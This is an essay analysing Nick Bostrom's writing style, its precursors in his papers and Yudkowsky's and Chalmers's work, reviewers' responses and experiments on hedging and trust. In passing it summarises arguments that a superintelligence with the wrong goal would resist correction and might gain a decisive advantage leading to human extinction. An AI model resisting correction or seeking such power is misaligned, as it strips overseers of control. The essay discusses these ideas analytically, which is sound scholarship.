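- **Crunch:** people survive in some form but never develop into "posthumanity".
- **Shriek:** posthumanity arrives, but only in a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- **Whimper:** a posthuman civilisation arises and gradually loses the things we value.

The names come from T. S. Eliot's line about how the world ends and from the title of the philosopher John Earman's book on general relativity. They are much more dramatic than "perverse instantiation" or "malignant failure", and they don't sound like engineering terms.

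By "posthumanity" Bostrom means a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater abilities and longer lives. Three of the four classes depend on this idea. A million years of contented human life with roughly today's technology would count as a crunch, and therefore as an existential disaster. Someone who doesn't want to become posthuman has good reason to reject the whole classification. In *Superintelligence* he instead defines existential catastrophe by the loss of value (p. 120), which requires readers to accept less.

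Little of the paper is about machines. In a rough ranking of bangs by probability, Bostrom puts "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. He gives it one short paragraph, with an example much like the book's machine that evaluates the Riemann hypothesis. He also lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the shrieks, so the paper's classes overlap, as the book's do.

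Bostrom was bolder about estimating the risk in 2002. He wrote that, in his subjective opinion, it would be "misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. That estimate covers every kind of existential disaster, not only those involving machines, but he gives no comparable figure in the main argument of *Superintelligence*.

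He also recommends a pre-emptive strike in one scenario. He asks readers to suppose that a laboratory has developed advanced nanotechnology, that destructive replicators are much easier to build than defences against them, and that other laboratories will soon catch up. If a country then refused all regulation, a pre-emptive strike would be "a responsibility that must not be abrogated". This is at least as extreme as the enforcement that Yudkowsky and Soares called for in 2025, but its many suppositions make it less likely to outrage readers.

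The paper already has the book's dry humour. Bostrom complains that scholars have written more about the dung fly than about existential risks. He also considers the rule of always choosing the action with the best worst case, and points out that every action could end in extinction. Under that rule, we should therefore ignore the future and start partying, an option he calls "indisputably attractive". The term "good-story bias" also comes from this paper.

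The paper was peer-reviewed, and Bostrom was at Yale when it came out, but the journal, formerly called the *Journal of Transhumanism*, was less academic than the paper's prose.

### The paperclip machine in six pages

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) promises only "a cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas", but the paper's six pages contain much of the book's argument. They include the paperclip machine and a chess program that is too narrow to count as superintelligent, though the paper uses Deep Blue and the book uses a different program.

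Bostrom lists eight claims as bullet points and hedges them in much the same way as in the book's preface. He writes that the emergence of superintelligence "may be sudden", but that once it exists it "will lead to more advanced superintelligence".

Bostrom's vocabulary is less settled here than in Superintelligence. He calls the possible sudden emergence of superintelligence "the singularity hypothesis", citing Vinge, and uses "supergoal", "top goal" and "top-level goal" for what he later calls a final goal. His list of technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop includes the "reanimation of cryonics patients", meaning people frozen after death in the hope of revival. That example could have put off sceptical philosophers.

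Bostrom argues in the paper that a machine would have reason not to change its top goal. If its goal were X and it altered itself to want Y instead, X would become less likely, so the change would be a mistake by its present standards. He uses this mainly as reassurance, because a machine that starts out friendly "can be relied on to stay friendly". In *Superintelligence* he uses the same reasoning mostly as a warning, since a machine that starts out with the wrong goal will resist correction.

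His advice changed too. In 2003 he concluded that people could probably minimise the overall risk by building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both technologies, whereas superintelligence, if it came first, might protect them from nanotechnology. If, for illustration, the risks were 20% for nanotechnology and 30% for superintelligence, the chance of surviving both would be 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, compared with 70% for superintelligence alone.

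The argument's weak point is its assumption that the 30% risk from superintelligence stays the same. If researchers used the extra years to cut that risk to 10%, waiting would give a 72% chance of survival, slightly better than not waiting. Much of the second half of *Superintelligence* is about work that could reduce the risk. The book's prose is about as calm as the 2003 paper's, but the paper would have left a reader wanting to hurry.

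### From the journal to the book

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012, in *Minds and Machines*), the last of the four papers, is the closest to the book. It states the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis under those names, and it includes the book's examples of Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill and of the sea squirt. Its argument no longer uses the terms "singularity" and "posthuman".

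Bostrom carefully separates intelligence from rationality, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he never minds pain due on a future Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom says he need not decide whether Parfit is right, because the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, and a machine with those abilities could be dangerous however odd its preferences.

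In a footnote, Bostrom credits the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro with the idea behind instrumental convergence but declines to use Omohundro's term, "AI drives", because a drive sounds like an urge. Nobody would say that people have a "drive" to fill out their tax returns, although doing so helps them achieve many of their other goals.

Bostrom strengthened some of the wording for the 2014 book. In the 2012 paper, a superintelligence that only calculates pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one with humane values, and in the book it is "in fact technically a lot easier" (p. 116). He also moved the remark that human beings "certainly constitute physical resources" from a footnote into the main text.

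The book's conclusion is also stronger. According to the paper's abstract, the two theses "point to some potential dangers", whereas the corresponding passage in the book ends with human extinction, partly because the book adds the premise that the first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage. But no new premise explains the change from "probably" to "in fact". The journal version was in places more cautious than the book, which might surprise readers who find the book heavily hedged.

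### Writing from Utopia

Bostrom published *Letter from Utopia* in April 2008, between the two papers of the second pair. (The *Los Angeles Review of Books* interview has the same title.) The 2008 piece is a letter to humanity signed "Your Possible Future Self", with exclamation marks, commands and many metaphors. The future self says that people in Utopia sprinkle pleasure in their tea, and wants the reader to defeat ageing, expand the mind and abolish misery.

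Bostrom made part of the same claim in the 2003 paper, where he wrote that a superintelligence could give us "indefinite lifespan", either through nanomedicine or by letting us upload ourselves. *Letter from Utopia* calls any death before the heat death of the universe premature "if your life is good". The claim is just as large in both, and even the letter includes a condition, but the letter tries to make readers want what the paper only describes as something a technology might do.

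Bostrom worked at the lyrical style as deliberately as he later worked at his qualifiers. An early version of *Letter from Utopia*, dated December 2005, tells readers to "find ways to reduce the rate of aging" and sets them the academic-sounding aim of "asymptotically zero involuntary mortality over cosmological timescales". He later added the command to turn one's biggest gun on ageing, and by the 2020 revision he had cut the word "asymptotically".

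The letter appeared in an academic journal, *Studies in Ethics, Law, and Technology*, in the same issue as articles on traffic deaths and military robots, but the journal evidently didn't require Bostrom to write in an academic style. He also didn't keep his literary and academic styles entirely separate. In the letter, joy turned into tears of gratitude would make rivers overflow, and he uses a similar image after a calculation in *Superintelligence*, where the tears fill the oceans every second (p. 103).

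### Yudkowsky at a university press

Also in 2008, Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote its chapter on AI, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". By then he was blogging almost daily.

Yudkowsky (2006) changed his style for this draft, numbering his sections, giving authors and dates in brackets, and adding a footnote that thanks his readers and accepts responsibility for any remaining errors. He also argues from published research, including an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil that he uses to show that people imagine non-human minds as human without noticing. Their subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places at once, but when they retold stories about God, they had him finish one task before starting the next.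 Another group did the same, less strongly, with stories about a supercomputer called Uncomp whose sensors covered the whole Earth.

Yudkowsky uses evolution to explain why people expect other minds to work like their own. If an adaptation needs ten genes, and only half the population has each one, one individual in 1,024 will have all ten. Complex adaptations can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone already has most of the parts. So people have much the same mental design, and our ancestors could predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place. There is no reason to expect that method to work on a machine. This argument is better than any in his early web essays, and a biologist could check it.

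Much of the voice survived, though. Yudkowsky opens by stating flatly that "by far the greatest danger" of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it, then tells a story about his father. He cites *The Matrix* as "Wachowski and Wachowski 1999". He strongly recommends that readers finish his other chapter, on cognitive biases, before continuing. He also says that he has found no major works on the subject to cite, which is an unusual thing for an academic to say, though it was nearly true.

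Bostrom took several ideas from Yudkowsky's chapter and presented them differently. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a huge map of possible minds with all of humanity in one tiny circle, and says that two AI designs might be less similar to each other than "you are to a petunia." Bostrom's 2012 paper describes humans as "a small and fairly tight cluster" in a space of minds, and compares Hannah Arendt with Benny Hill instead of a person with a petunia. Yudkowsky also mocks the pulp magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if an insect would find her attractive. Bostrom quotes most of that passage, so the joke appears in *Minds and Machines* in Yudkowsky's words.

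Bostrom and Yudkowsky also wrote a paper together, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), a draft for a Cambridge handbook. It lists sober requirements for algorithms that take over social functions, such as transparency and predictability, and ends the list with a tendency not to make innocent victims scream.

### Philosophers who kept "singularity"

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers was already famous for his work on consciousness when he spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2009. The lecture grew into a journal article of nearly sixty pages, *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). Its central argument has three premises and a conclusion:

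1. There will be AI of human level before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is such AI, there will be AI more intelligent than any human soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will be superintelligence soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers puts nearly all his doubt into one defined phrase, "absent defeaters", and repeats it in every line. This is clearer than Bostrom's "may", "might well" and "could easily", and critics can see at once what to challenge. It also makes the conclusion weaker than it looks, because someone who expects a ban can accept all three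 premises and still doubt that superintelligence will ever exist.

The argument does not cover whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Chalmers takes that up afterwards, when he asks how people could improve the chances of a good outcome. The last part of *The Singularity* is about uploading, and whether an uploaded person would be conscious and still be the same person.

Chalmers used the word "singularity", which Bostrom avoided. His reply to critics, *The singularity* (Chalmers, 2012), defines it as an intelligence explosion. Philosophers and scientists still took him seriously, and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* printed 26 responses. A careful author could therefore have defined the word and used it. But Chalmers probably risked less by doing so, because his reputation didn't depend on the subject and he wasn't, like Bostrom, a founder of the World Transhumanist Association.

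The Springer volume *Singularity Hypotheses* had four editors, who presented it as a scientific and philosophical assessment. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the Singularity Institute, contributed "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". They argue that there is "a substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100 and, if it arrives, "a good chance" that vastly superhuman AI will follow. They also argue that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "could destroy everything we value", while a controlled one could do enormous good.

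These hedges would fit easily into *Superintelligence*. But Muehlhauser also wrote the parable about the disembodied spirit who finds the universe worse than *Seinfeld*, so Bostrom was not the only person in the field who wrote in two registers. The volume also prints a response by Robin Hanson directly after the chapter, so readers get objections from an actual critic instead of an imaginary one, which neither the blogs nor Bostrom's book could offer in the same form.

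### What was left for the book to add

By 2012 Bostrom had written about almost every step of the book's argument, but in different places and with different emphasis:

| Step | 1998 | 2002 | 2003 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fast rise to superintelligence | expected "soon" after human level | possible, with an uploaded mind as the example | perhaps "a matter of days" | not argued |
| Power for the first one | not discussed | assumed in a clause | "quite possibly" unrivalled | a special case |
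| Goals unlike ours | a "contentious topic" | a programming mistake | paperclips | a named thesis |
| Pursuit of resources | not discussed | one example | one example | a named thesis |
| What to do | no advice | build it early | build it early, "with great care" | don't rely on a machine's good behaviour |

The book mainly added length. Bostrom had room for two chapters on speed and power, which the papers mostly took for granted, and for several more on methods of control. The length also meant that he had to use one term for each idea. Calling the same thing a supergoal and a top goal doesn't cause much confusion in six pages, but over 260 pages readers would start to wonder whether he meant two different things.

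Oxford University Press had already published Yudkowsky's chapter, which warned that a badly designed AI could kill everyone, so the publisher of Superintelligence mattered less than it may seem. But the chapter appeared in a large collection alongside others on asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, and a reader could finish the volume thinking of AI as one worry among many. In 2014 the press published a whole book on the subject by an Oxford professor. It began with a fable about sparrows, and readers didn't need to know Hume to follow it.

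## What the style was meant to do and how readers responded

By 2014 Bostrom had been writing like an analytic philosopher for sixteen years, so he may have written a calm, heavily qualified book about superintelligence simply out of habit. But he also had a motive to write that way, because he knew that people who wrote about the subject in other styles had a poor reputation.

### Was it a strategy?

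Bostrom told Khatchadourian, "Traditionally, this topic domain has been occupied by cranks." His examples were the popular media, science fiction and retired physicists who can no longer do serious work and write popular books instead. He thought serious research was scarce largely because "academics don't want to be conflated with flaky, crackpot type of things".

Academics had reason to worry. In 2009 the main professional association of AI researchers held a panel on the long-term future of their field. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the panel's conclusion, which was sceptical of the "radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". It also collects insults that sceptics have used for people who worry about AI, including "crypto-religious", "fearmongers" and "AI weenies". Yampolskiy shares the worry and calls the most extreme sceptics "deniers", so he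 is not neutral, but the insults are genuine. Anyone who wanted these researchers to listen was better off not sounding like a futurist.

In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with the *Los Angeles Review of Books* a couple of years after the book came out, Bostrom described three aims. He wanted to get people to take the risk seriously, to break the problem into smaller ones that researchers could study, and to give readers a more realistic picture of the future. The second aim would explain many of the book's definitions and classifications. Researchers can look for flaws in "boxing" or "domesticity" because Bostrom defines both terms, whereas they can't do much with a general warning that machines may be dangerous.

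Bostrom wanted a particular kind of attention, though a more alarming book might have served the first aim just as well. When his interviewer suggested that the book might have caused much more panic if readers could really picture its bleakest scenarios, he replied, "Panic is not what we need." He also worried that AI developers who felt cast as villains might close ranks and deny that there was any risk. The book gives them little to complain about, since its nearest thing to a villain is the imaginary Dr. T. R. Eason, who appears only in an endnote. But Bostrom raised this worry while discussing how the debate had developed, so it may not have been on his mind when he was writing.

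Khatchadourian also saw Bostrom adapt his message to his audience. In 2015 he spoke to a hall full of AI researchers at the Royal Society in London. He began by assuring them that it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. He avoided discussing existential risk, but still pressed them to think about the danger of building an AI without regard to its ethical design.

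The first evidence on the other side comes from Bostrom himself, who told the *Los Angeles Review of Books* that he didn't really have an audience in mind and wrote what an earlier version of himself would have found useful. He says the same in the preface, where he admits that this "could prove a narrow demographic". He also talks about precision as if he simply likes it. He tends to avoid the word "exponential" because people now use it to mean "fast". He said that if there were a more rigorous or even mathematical way to study the future, "I would do that instead."

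Bostrom more readily admitted that the vivid passages had a purpose. He said he occasionally tries to get people to lift their gaze from the plot of soil in front of them to the horizon or the stars, and guessed that his "attempts at poetic wording" came from that. By his own account, then, he used images such as the oceans of teardrops to move readers and relied on definitions for accuracy.

Authors' accounts of their own motives aren't reliable, especially when given to an admirer, so it helps to look at how Bostrom wrote when he had nothing to gain by sounding respectable. In 1998 he posted a careful definition of superintelligence to the Extropians' mailing list, for transhumanists who already took the subject seriously.

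His revisions are also evidence against the idea that he hedged to win over sceptical academics. When he moved his remark about pi-calculating machines from the 2012 article into the book, he dropped a "probably", and a writer with that aim would more likely have added one.

His choice of hedges doesn't look calculated to persuade either. In six experiments, marketing researchers found that hedges persuade better if they suggest a high likelihood or take a personal perspective, as "I think" does, because the writer then seems more confident. The hedges Bostrom uses most in the preface and the opening of chapter 8 are "may", "might" and "could", which are weak and impersonal but suit a writer who isn't sure.

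Strategy explains Bostrom's vocabulary better than it explains his hedges. He said he avoided "singularity" partly because of its aura, which matters only for its effect on readers. Defining terms and qualifying claims was an old habit of his. He may well have noticed that the habit was also useful, but there is no evidence that he adopted it for that reason.

### Reviewers on the prose

Reviewers disagreed about whether the book was easy to read. The writer Calum Chace thought that Bostrom could write very well, but that his search for precision often led him into "an overly academic style". He objected to Bostrom's use of "modulo", "percept" and "irenic" without explanation. Clive Cookson of the *Financial Times* complained of occasional "opaque language" that revealed Bostrom as a philosophy professor, and Tom Chivers of the *Daily Telegraph* found the book hard to read but rewarding.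 But Joel Thomas, reviewing it for the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, whose readers tolerate a lot of jargon, praised its clear style and its lack of "overly technical jargon".

The three reviewers who found the prose difficult still thought well of the book. This could be because difficulty makes a book seem serious, or because they liked the argument enough to put up with the prose.

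In the journal *Philosophy*, Sheldon Richmond judged *Superintelligence* "more realistic" than Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Bostrom probably welcomed this, since he had carefully avoided Kurzweil's vocabulary. But Richmond may have been responding to the claims as much as to the style, because Kurzweil, unlike Bostrom, sets a date for the singularity and expects it to go well.

Khatchadourian called the book "analytical in tone and often lucidly argued", apart from its moments of messianic urgency. He sensed an argument building up under the "exhaustive mapping of scenarios", and perhaps "a fear of being forthright about it". He also found some passages too speculative to take seriously. His example is the sentence in which Bostrom supposes that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455 and asks, "then what?" This is a poor example, because Bostrom is making fun of the number and goes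 on to say that we would have no idea what such an AI could do.

The PopMatters reviewer enjoyed the contrast between the book's calm prose and its subject. *There's a Perverse Thrill in Reading a Book* calls the preface's talk of a last challenge "a suitably apocalyptic entry point" and describes the case that follows as "full of caveats and qualifications". The reviewer found the logic hard to fault, but evidently still noticed how many steps it took, despite the hedging. In places, the reviewer thought, Bostrom was "balancing improbability atop improbability", as when he discusses the rights of workers in simulated worlds.

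Ten years after the book came out, Quillette's *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On* credited it with doing more than any other to move concern about AI safety from "silly" to "serious". The article says little about the prose and disagrees with most of the argument. Its author complains that Bostrom "lets his speculative imagination run wild".

A review can also show what a reader took away from the hedges, since reviewers have to put the argument in their own words.

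| Claim | Bostrom's wording | A reviewer's version |
|---|---|---|
| People will build such a machine | "If some day we build machine brains" (p. vii) | PopMatters: "the inevitable future when we are able to create" one |
| The rise will be fast | "will likely be explosive" (p. 65) | Chace: superintelligence comes "very soon after its creation" |
| The first one gains decisive power | "might well get" it (p. 115) | Quillette: "will attain" it |
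| The outcome is extinction | "could easily" be (p. 116) | Quillette: "(very likely) doom" |

All four changes make Bostrom sound surer than he was, and he had warned readers in the preface that he had placed each qualifier deliberately. But these are only four examples from three reviewers, picked because the wording changed. All summaries lose some detail, and the PopMatters reviewer keeps a "perhaps" elsewhere.

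Readers didn't always preserve his definitions either. The *Quillette* article presents the orthogonality thesis as the idea that a machine's goals may be "at variance with" those of humanity. Bostrom's thesis is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, which is compatible with a machine whose goals match ours exactly. A finding by Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) in *Method, Mind, and Morality* may help to explain such changes. After interviewing 57 AI professionals and analysing millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, they concluded that nuanced positions on AI are hard to promote because people fall back on familiar frames.

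### Experiments on hedging and trust

Experimenters have often tested whether admitting uncertainty makes people trust a writer less. They usually report the effect as *d*, which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

The experiment closest to Bostrom's case is by Durik and colleagues (2008), who tested hedges in persuasive arguments. According to the summary in Gretton and Mastroianni's *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025), colloquial hedges such as "sort of" gave people a worse impression of the writer than no hedges, but professional ones such as "may" did not. The difference appeared only among participants with lower scores for scientific reasoning, and the summary doesn't give its size. Bostrom's hedges are nearly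 all professional, so they probably didn't harm his reputation, but the experiment gives no reason to think they improved it.

His references may have helped him more. Thiebach, Mayweg-Paus and Jucks, in *Markers of Tentativeness as a hint to fragile and conflicting evidence*, varied the signs of tentativeness in scientific texts about children's use of computers. Readers found arguments significantly stronger and more credible when the text referred to the source of its information. This is a reason to think citations add to a book's authority, though we can't tell from it whether 554 endnotes add more than fifty would.

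Most of the larger experiments concern numbers in the news. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues describe four online experiments and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only the estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. Trust in the estimate alone averaged 4.52. Adding the range made no significant difference (4.31), but adding the sentence lowered trust to 3.51.

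The table sets their pooled results beside later work.

| Source | Comparison | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, online | explicit sentence against none | 4,249 people in all four experiments | trust in the number *d* = −0.55, in its source −0.21 |
| van der Bles and colleagues, online | numerical range against none | the same experiments | trust in the number *d* = −0.15, in its source about zero |
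| van der Bles and colleagues, BBC News | a range, or the word "estimated", against neither | 1,531 readers | no significant effect on trust |
| Kerr and colleagues | numerical range against none | 10,519 people | slightly less trust in the number, no effect on trust in its source |
| Guo and colleagues | gaps in knowledge, in science communication | 43 articles | credibility *d* = 0.09, no significant effect on attitudes |
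| Dries and colleagues | stated uncertainty against none | 28 studies | no overall effect on trust in the source |

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) used figures about COVID-19. The last two rows are meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting a gap in knowledge slightly raised credibility, while reporting disagreement among experts slightly lowered it (*d* = −0.12). *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 of its 28 studies found no effect.

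Most of these effects are tiny. With a *d* of 0.09, about 54% of the people who read about the uncertainty would rate the text as more credible than the average person who didn't, where 50% would mean no effect. The exception is the explicit sentence, which lowered trust in the number quite a lot. Bostrom's admission that many of his points are "probably wrong" (p. viii) is a much stronger sentence of the same kind. If the result carries over, the admission made readers trust the book's claims less, as they should when a claim is uncertain, but did little damage to their trust in Bostrom.

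Single words had much less effect. When van der Bles and colleagues added only "estimated" to a figure, readers didn't consider it any less certain. If readers also overlook "may" and "might", that would help explain how reviewers turned "might well get" into "will attain". But the experiments were about present facts, which people usually expect to be exact, unlike forecasts about superintelligence.

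Readers' prior beliefs may also matter. Two experiments, on COVID-19 vaccines (600 people) and extreme weather (1,001 people), found that admitting uncertainty increased trust when the evidence went against a person's beliefs and reduced it when the evidence agreed with them. This pattern would suit Bostrom well, because his hedges would increase trust among readers who thought the idea of AI risk was silly and reduce it mostly among those who already agreed with him.

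The evidence is mixed on whether hedging also helps an author who later turns out to be wrong. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which people learned that a vaccine worked less well than a government representative had said. People lost less trust in the representative if the original message had mentioned uncertainty. But *We Might Be Wrong* (2019) reports no clear evidence that hedging protects a speaker's reputation. Gretton and Mastroianni also know of no research on what happens when a writer expresses uncertainty repeatedly over time, as Bostrom does for 260 pages.

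Trusting a writer is also different from being persuaded. In *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength*, Quensel, Falk and Lapesa (2025) found that hedging and storytelling have contrasting effects on an argument's objective quality and its subjective quality, which includes how persuasive people find it. Bostrom uses both devices, sometimes on the same subject, so even a reliable result about trust would not show how many readers he persuaded.

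### Scott Alexander's five essays

In September 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander tested whole essays about AI risk on readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex. *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016) invited everyone to take part, especially people who thought the subject was stupid. Participants could stop reading whenever they liked, because holding a reader's attention is part of being persuasive.

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes how Alexander assigned each person one of five essays, using the last digit of their date of birth. Four were about AI risk: a long popular piece from the blog Wait But Why, a draft of Alexander's own list of questions and answers, and essays by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a simulation and served as a control. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10%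 of readers were fairly sure who had written theirs. According to one commenter's count, 3,627 people took part.

On a scale from 1 to 10, people's concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points. All four AI essays did significantly better than the control, but the differences between the four were not significant. A month later about two-thirds of the effect remained, among the 2,347 people who came back. Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument:

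| How likely is it that ... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| it will become superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| it will become superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Readers thought a very fast takeoff was the least likely step in Bostrom's argument, both before and after reading. His case depends on that step more than on any other.

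Cantor's essay, "Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI", is the most interesting one for judging Bostrom's style. Several commenters disliked it for sounding academic. One objected to "actualize" and "not-insignificant". Another gave up in the second paragraph and blamed bad luck for getting "the 'respectable' essay". A third had no complaints and thought its greatest advantage might be that it sounded "mainstream", which is more or less the argument for writing like Bostrom.

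Cantor explained in the comments that he had stated each claim, raised the most common objection and then answered it. Bostrom often does the same. At least one reader stopped where Cantor assumed she would expect a clever machine to see that paperclips are a stupid goal. She had grown up on science fiction, expected no such thing, and felt he was talking down to her. Cantor replied that he had thought most readers would make that mistake. They may both have been right, since answering an objection that most readers have can still put off those who don't.

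His essay was at first about as persuasive as the others, though by his own estimate it was only about a fifth as long. Its effect faded more over the following month. Alexander attributed that to noise, and he was probably right.

Style may still matter even though the essays showed no significant difference. If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 725 people. A standard deviation of 2.5 points in their answers is a guess, but a plausible one for this scale. With those numbers, a real difference of a quarter of a point between two essays, which is half the total effect, would have only about an even chance of reaching significance.

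The participants were also unusual. They were reading a blog whose author takes the risk seriously, and about 60% of them already knew the debate fairly well. One commenter suspected that people had raised their scores out of politeness. The 38% who knew only a little about the subject moved by 0.8 points, but Alexander didn't think this was clearly different from the average.

### The missing comparison

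None of these experiments compared Bostrom's style with another while keeping the content the same. Alexander's essays differed in length, examples and arguments as well as style. The hedging experiments kept the content nearly the same, but they used statistics or short texts rather than a book.

A direct test would give different groups of readers different versions of the same passage. The versions might be part of chapter 8 as Bostrom wrote it, the same text in the vocabulary of LessWrong, and the original without its notes. Readers would then say how likely they thought the conclusion was, how much they trusted the author and, a month later, what they remembered him claiming. The experiment would be large but possible, needing about 1,900 readers per version for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.09 that Guo and colleagues found.

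Hedges would be the hardest part of the style to test, because changing a hedge also changes the claim. "The outcome will be extinction" is a stronger claim than "the outcome could easily be extinction", so people should find it less credible. An experiment could avoid this problem by giving every version the same explicit probability and varying only the words around it.

### Other explanations for the book's success

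In August 2014, *Superintelligence* ranked seventeenth on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books, and its influence went well beyond its sales. The prose may have contributed, as may several other factors.

The name of Oxford, Bostrom's university and publisher, gave editors and academics a reason to open *Superintelligence*. But a chapter by Yudkowsky in a 2008 Oxford volume had given much the same warning without becoming famous, so the name alone was not enough to make the book famous.

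At the start of August 2014 Elon Musk promoted the book on Twitter, adding that AI was "Potentially more dangerous than nukes", and in March 2015 Bill Gates said that he would highly recommend it. These endorsements must have brought in many readers who never look at book reviews, but they can't explain the first attention the book received, because the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian* had both reviewed it by 17 July 2014. Musk later pledged ten million dollars for research on AI safety, and grants can make a subject respectable faster than prose style can. Khatchadourian reports that researchers applied for the money instead of mocking him.

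The style may have helped to produce the endorsements, so the two aren't entirely competing explanations for the book's reception. If Musk and Gates took the book seriously partly because it was calm and thorough, then the prose indirectly contributed to the effect of their praise. Both men stressed the danger in their published praise, which doesn't settle whether the style influenced them.

Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, is probably the most important rival explanation. From about 2010 it produced rapid improvements in speech recognition, translation and computer vision. Khatchadourian reports that Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, said in October 2014 that machines would need another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years, before they could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote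 captions for photographs. Poggio replied that the system didn't understand what it saw. Researchers who had seen a few surprises like this had reason to reconsider long-range risks whether or not they had read Bostrom.

Their two meetings on the subject fit this explanation. The 2009 panel was sceptical. In January 2015, a conference in Puerto Rico led to an open letter, signed by many prominent researchers, that called for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Deep learning and Bostrom's book had both arrived between the two meetings, so we can't tell from the change of mood how much each contributed. Even Quillette, which gives the book much credit, says that the issue was getting legislative attention in 2024 "mainly because" OpenAI had built systems of the kinds that Bostrom called oracles and genies.

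The sober manner of *Superintelligence* may have helped it more in 2014, when most people's idea of dangerous AI still came from films, than it would have in 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller that year without Oxford's name or careful hedges, but its readers had been using ChatGPT for almost three years.

Bostrom's prose changed little between 1998 and 2014, while the attention he received grew enormously. This counts against giving the style most of the credit for that attention, though it could still have been necessary. When researchers began to worry about AI risk, they had a book they could cite without embarrassment. Bostrom had been practising that way of writing through what he called "all these long years when nobody else seemed to pay attention at all".

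## Does careful prose stand in for evidence?

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so Bostrom had to make his case with reasoning, analogies and thought experiments. His careful wording makes the case look solid, and critics have asked how solid it really is. Some accuse him of making a remote possibility seem urgent, or of making his guesses impossible to refute. Others think he disguised an ideology, and a few complain that he was too careful to tell readers how bad things were.

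### From "if" to "then"

*If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) complained about a habit of argument among ethicists who wrote about nanotechnology. They start with a technology that might exist one day and end with a consequence that demands attention now. Along the way the "if" drops out, and "an imagined future overwhelms the present". In one of Nordmann's examples, if people could ever abolish ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. This gets shortened to the claim that anyone who questions the research today is complicit in murder, which skips the question of whether the research could ever work.

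He also thinks that ethical concern is scarce and that speculation wastes it. An ethicist who spends a year on immortality has no time that year for deep-brain stimulation, an existing treatment for tremors and depression that can abruptly change a patient's mood when the device is switched on.

Nordmann's targets included Bostrom, who wrote in a 2006 essay that assuming AI to be impossible or thousands of years away "seems at least as unwarranted" as assuming the opposite, and concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann objected that this treats a lack of certainty as if it made both outcomes equally likely. The objection is a little harsh, because Bostrom asked people only to consider the possibility, and it is reasonable to consider something with a 10% chance. But the fact that nobody can rule something out is a very weak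 reason to study it, since that is true of almost everything.

*Superintelligence* has better reasons than that, but it also gradually drops the "if", over 239 pages instead of one sentence. On page 21 Bostrom gives a heavily hedged summary of what experts expect and says that the topic is "worth a closer look". On page 127 the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome still follows an "if". On page 260 he writes that we can perceive, "if but dimly", the "essential task of our age", which hedges how clearly we see the task but no longer whether it is the essential one.

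A topic that deserves a closer look might occupy a dozen researchers, whereas the essential task of an age has to take priority over climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons. In the chapters between these two claims, Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be dangerous and that an enormous future is at stake, but he adds little to the evidence that one is coming.

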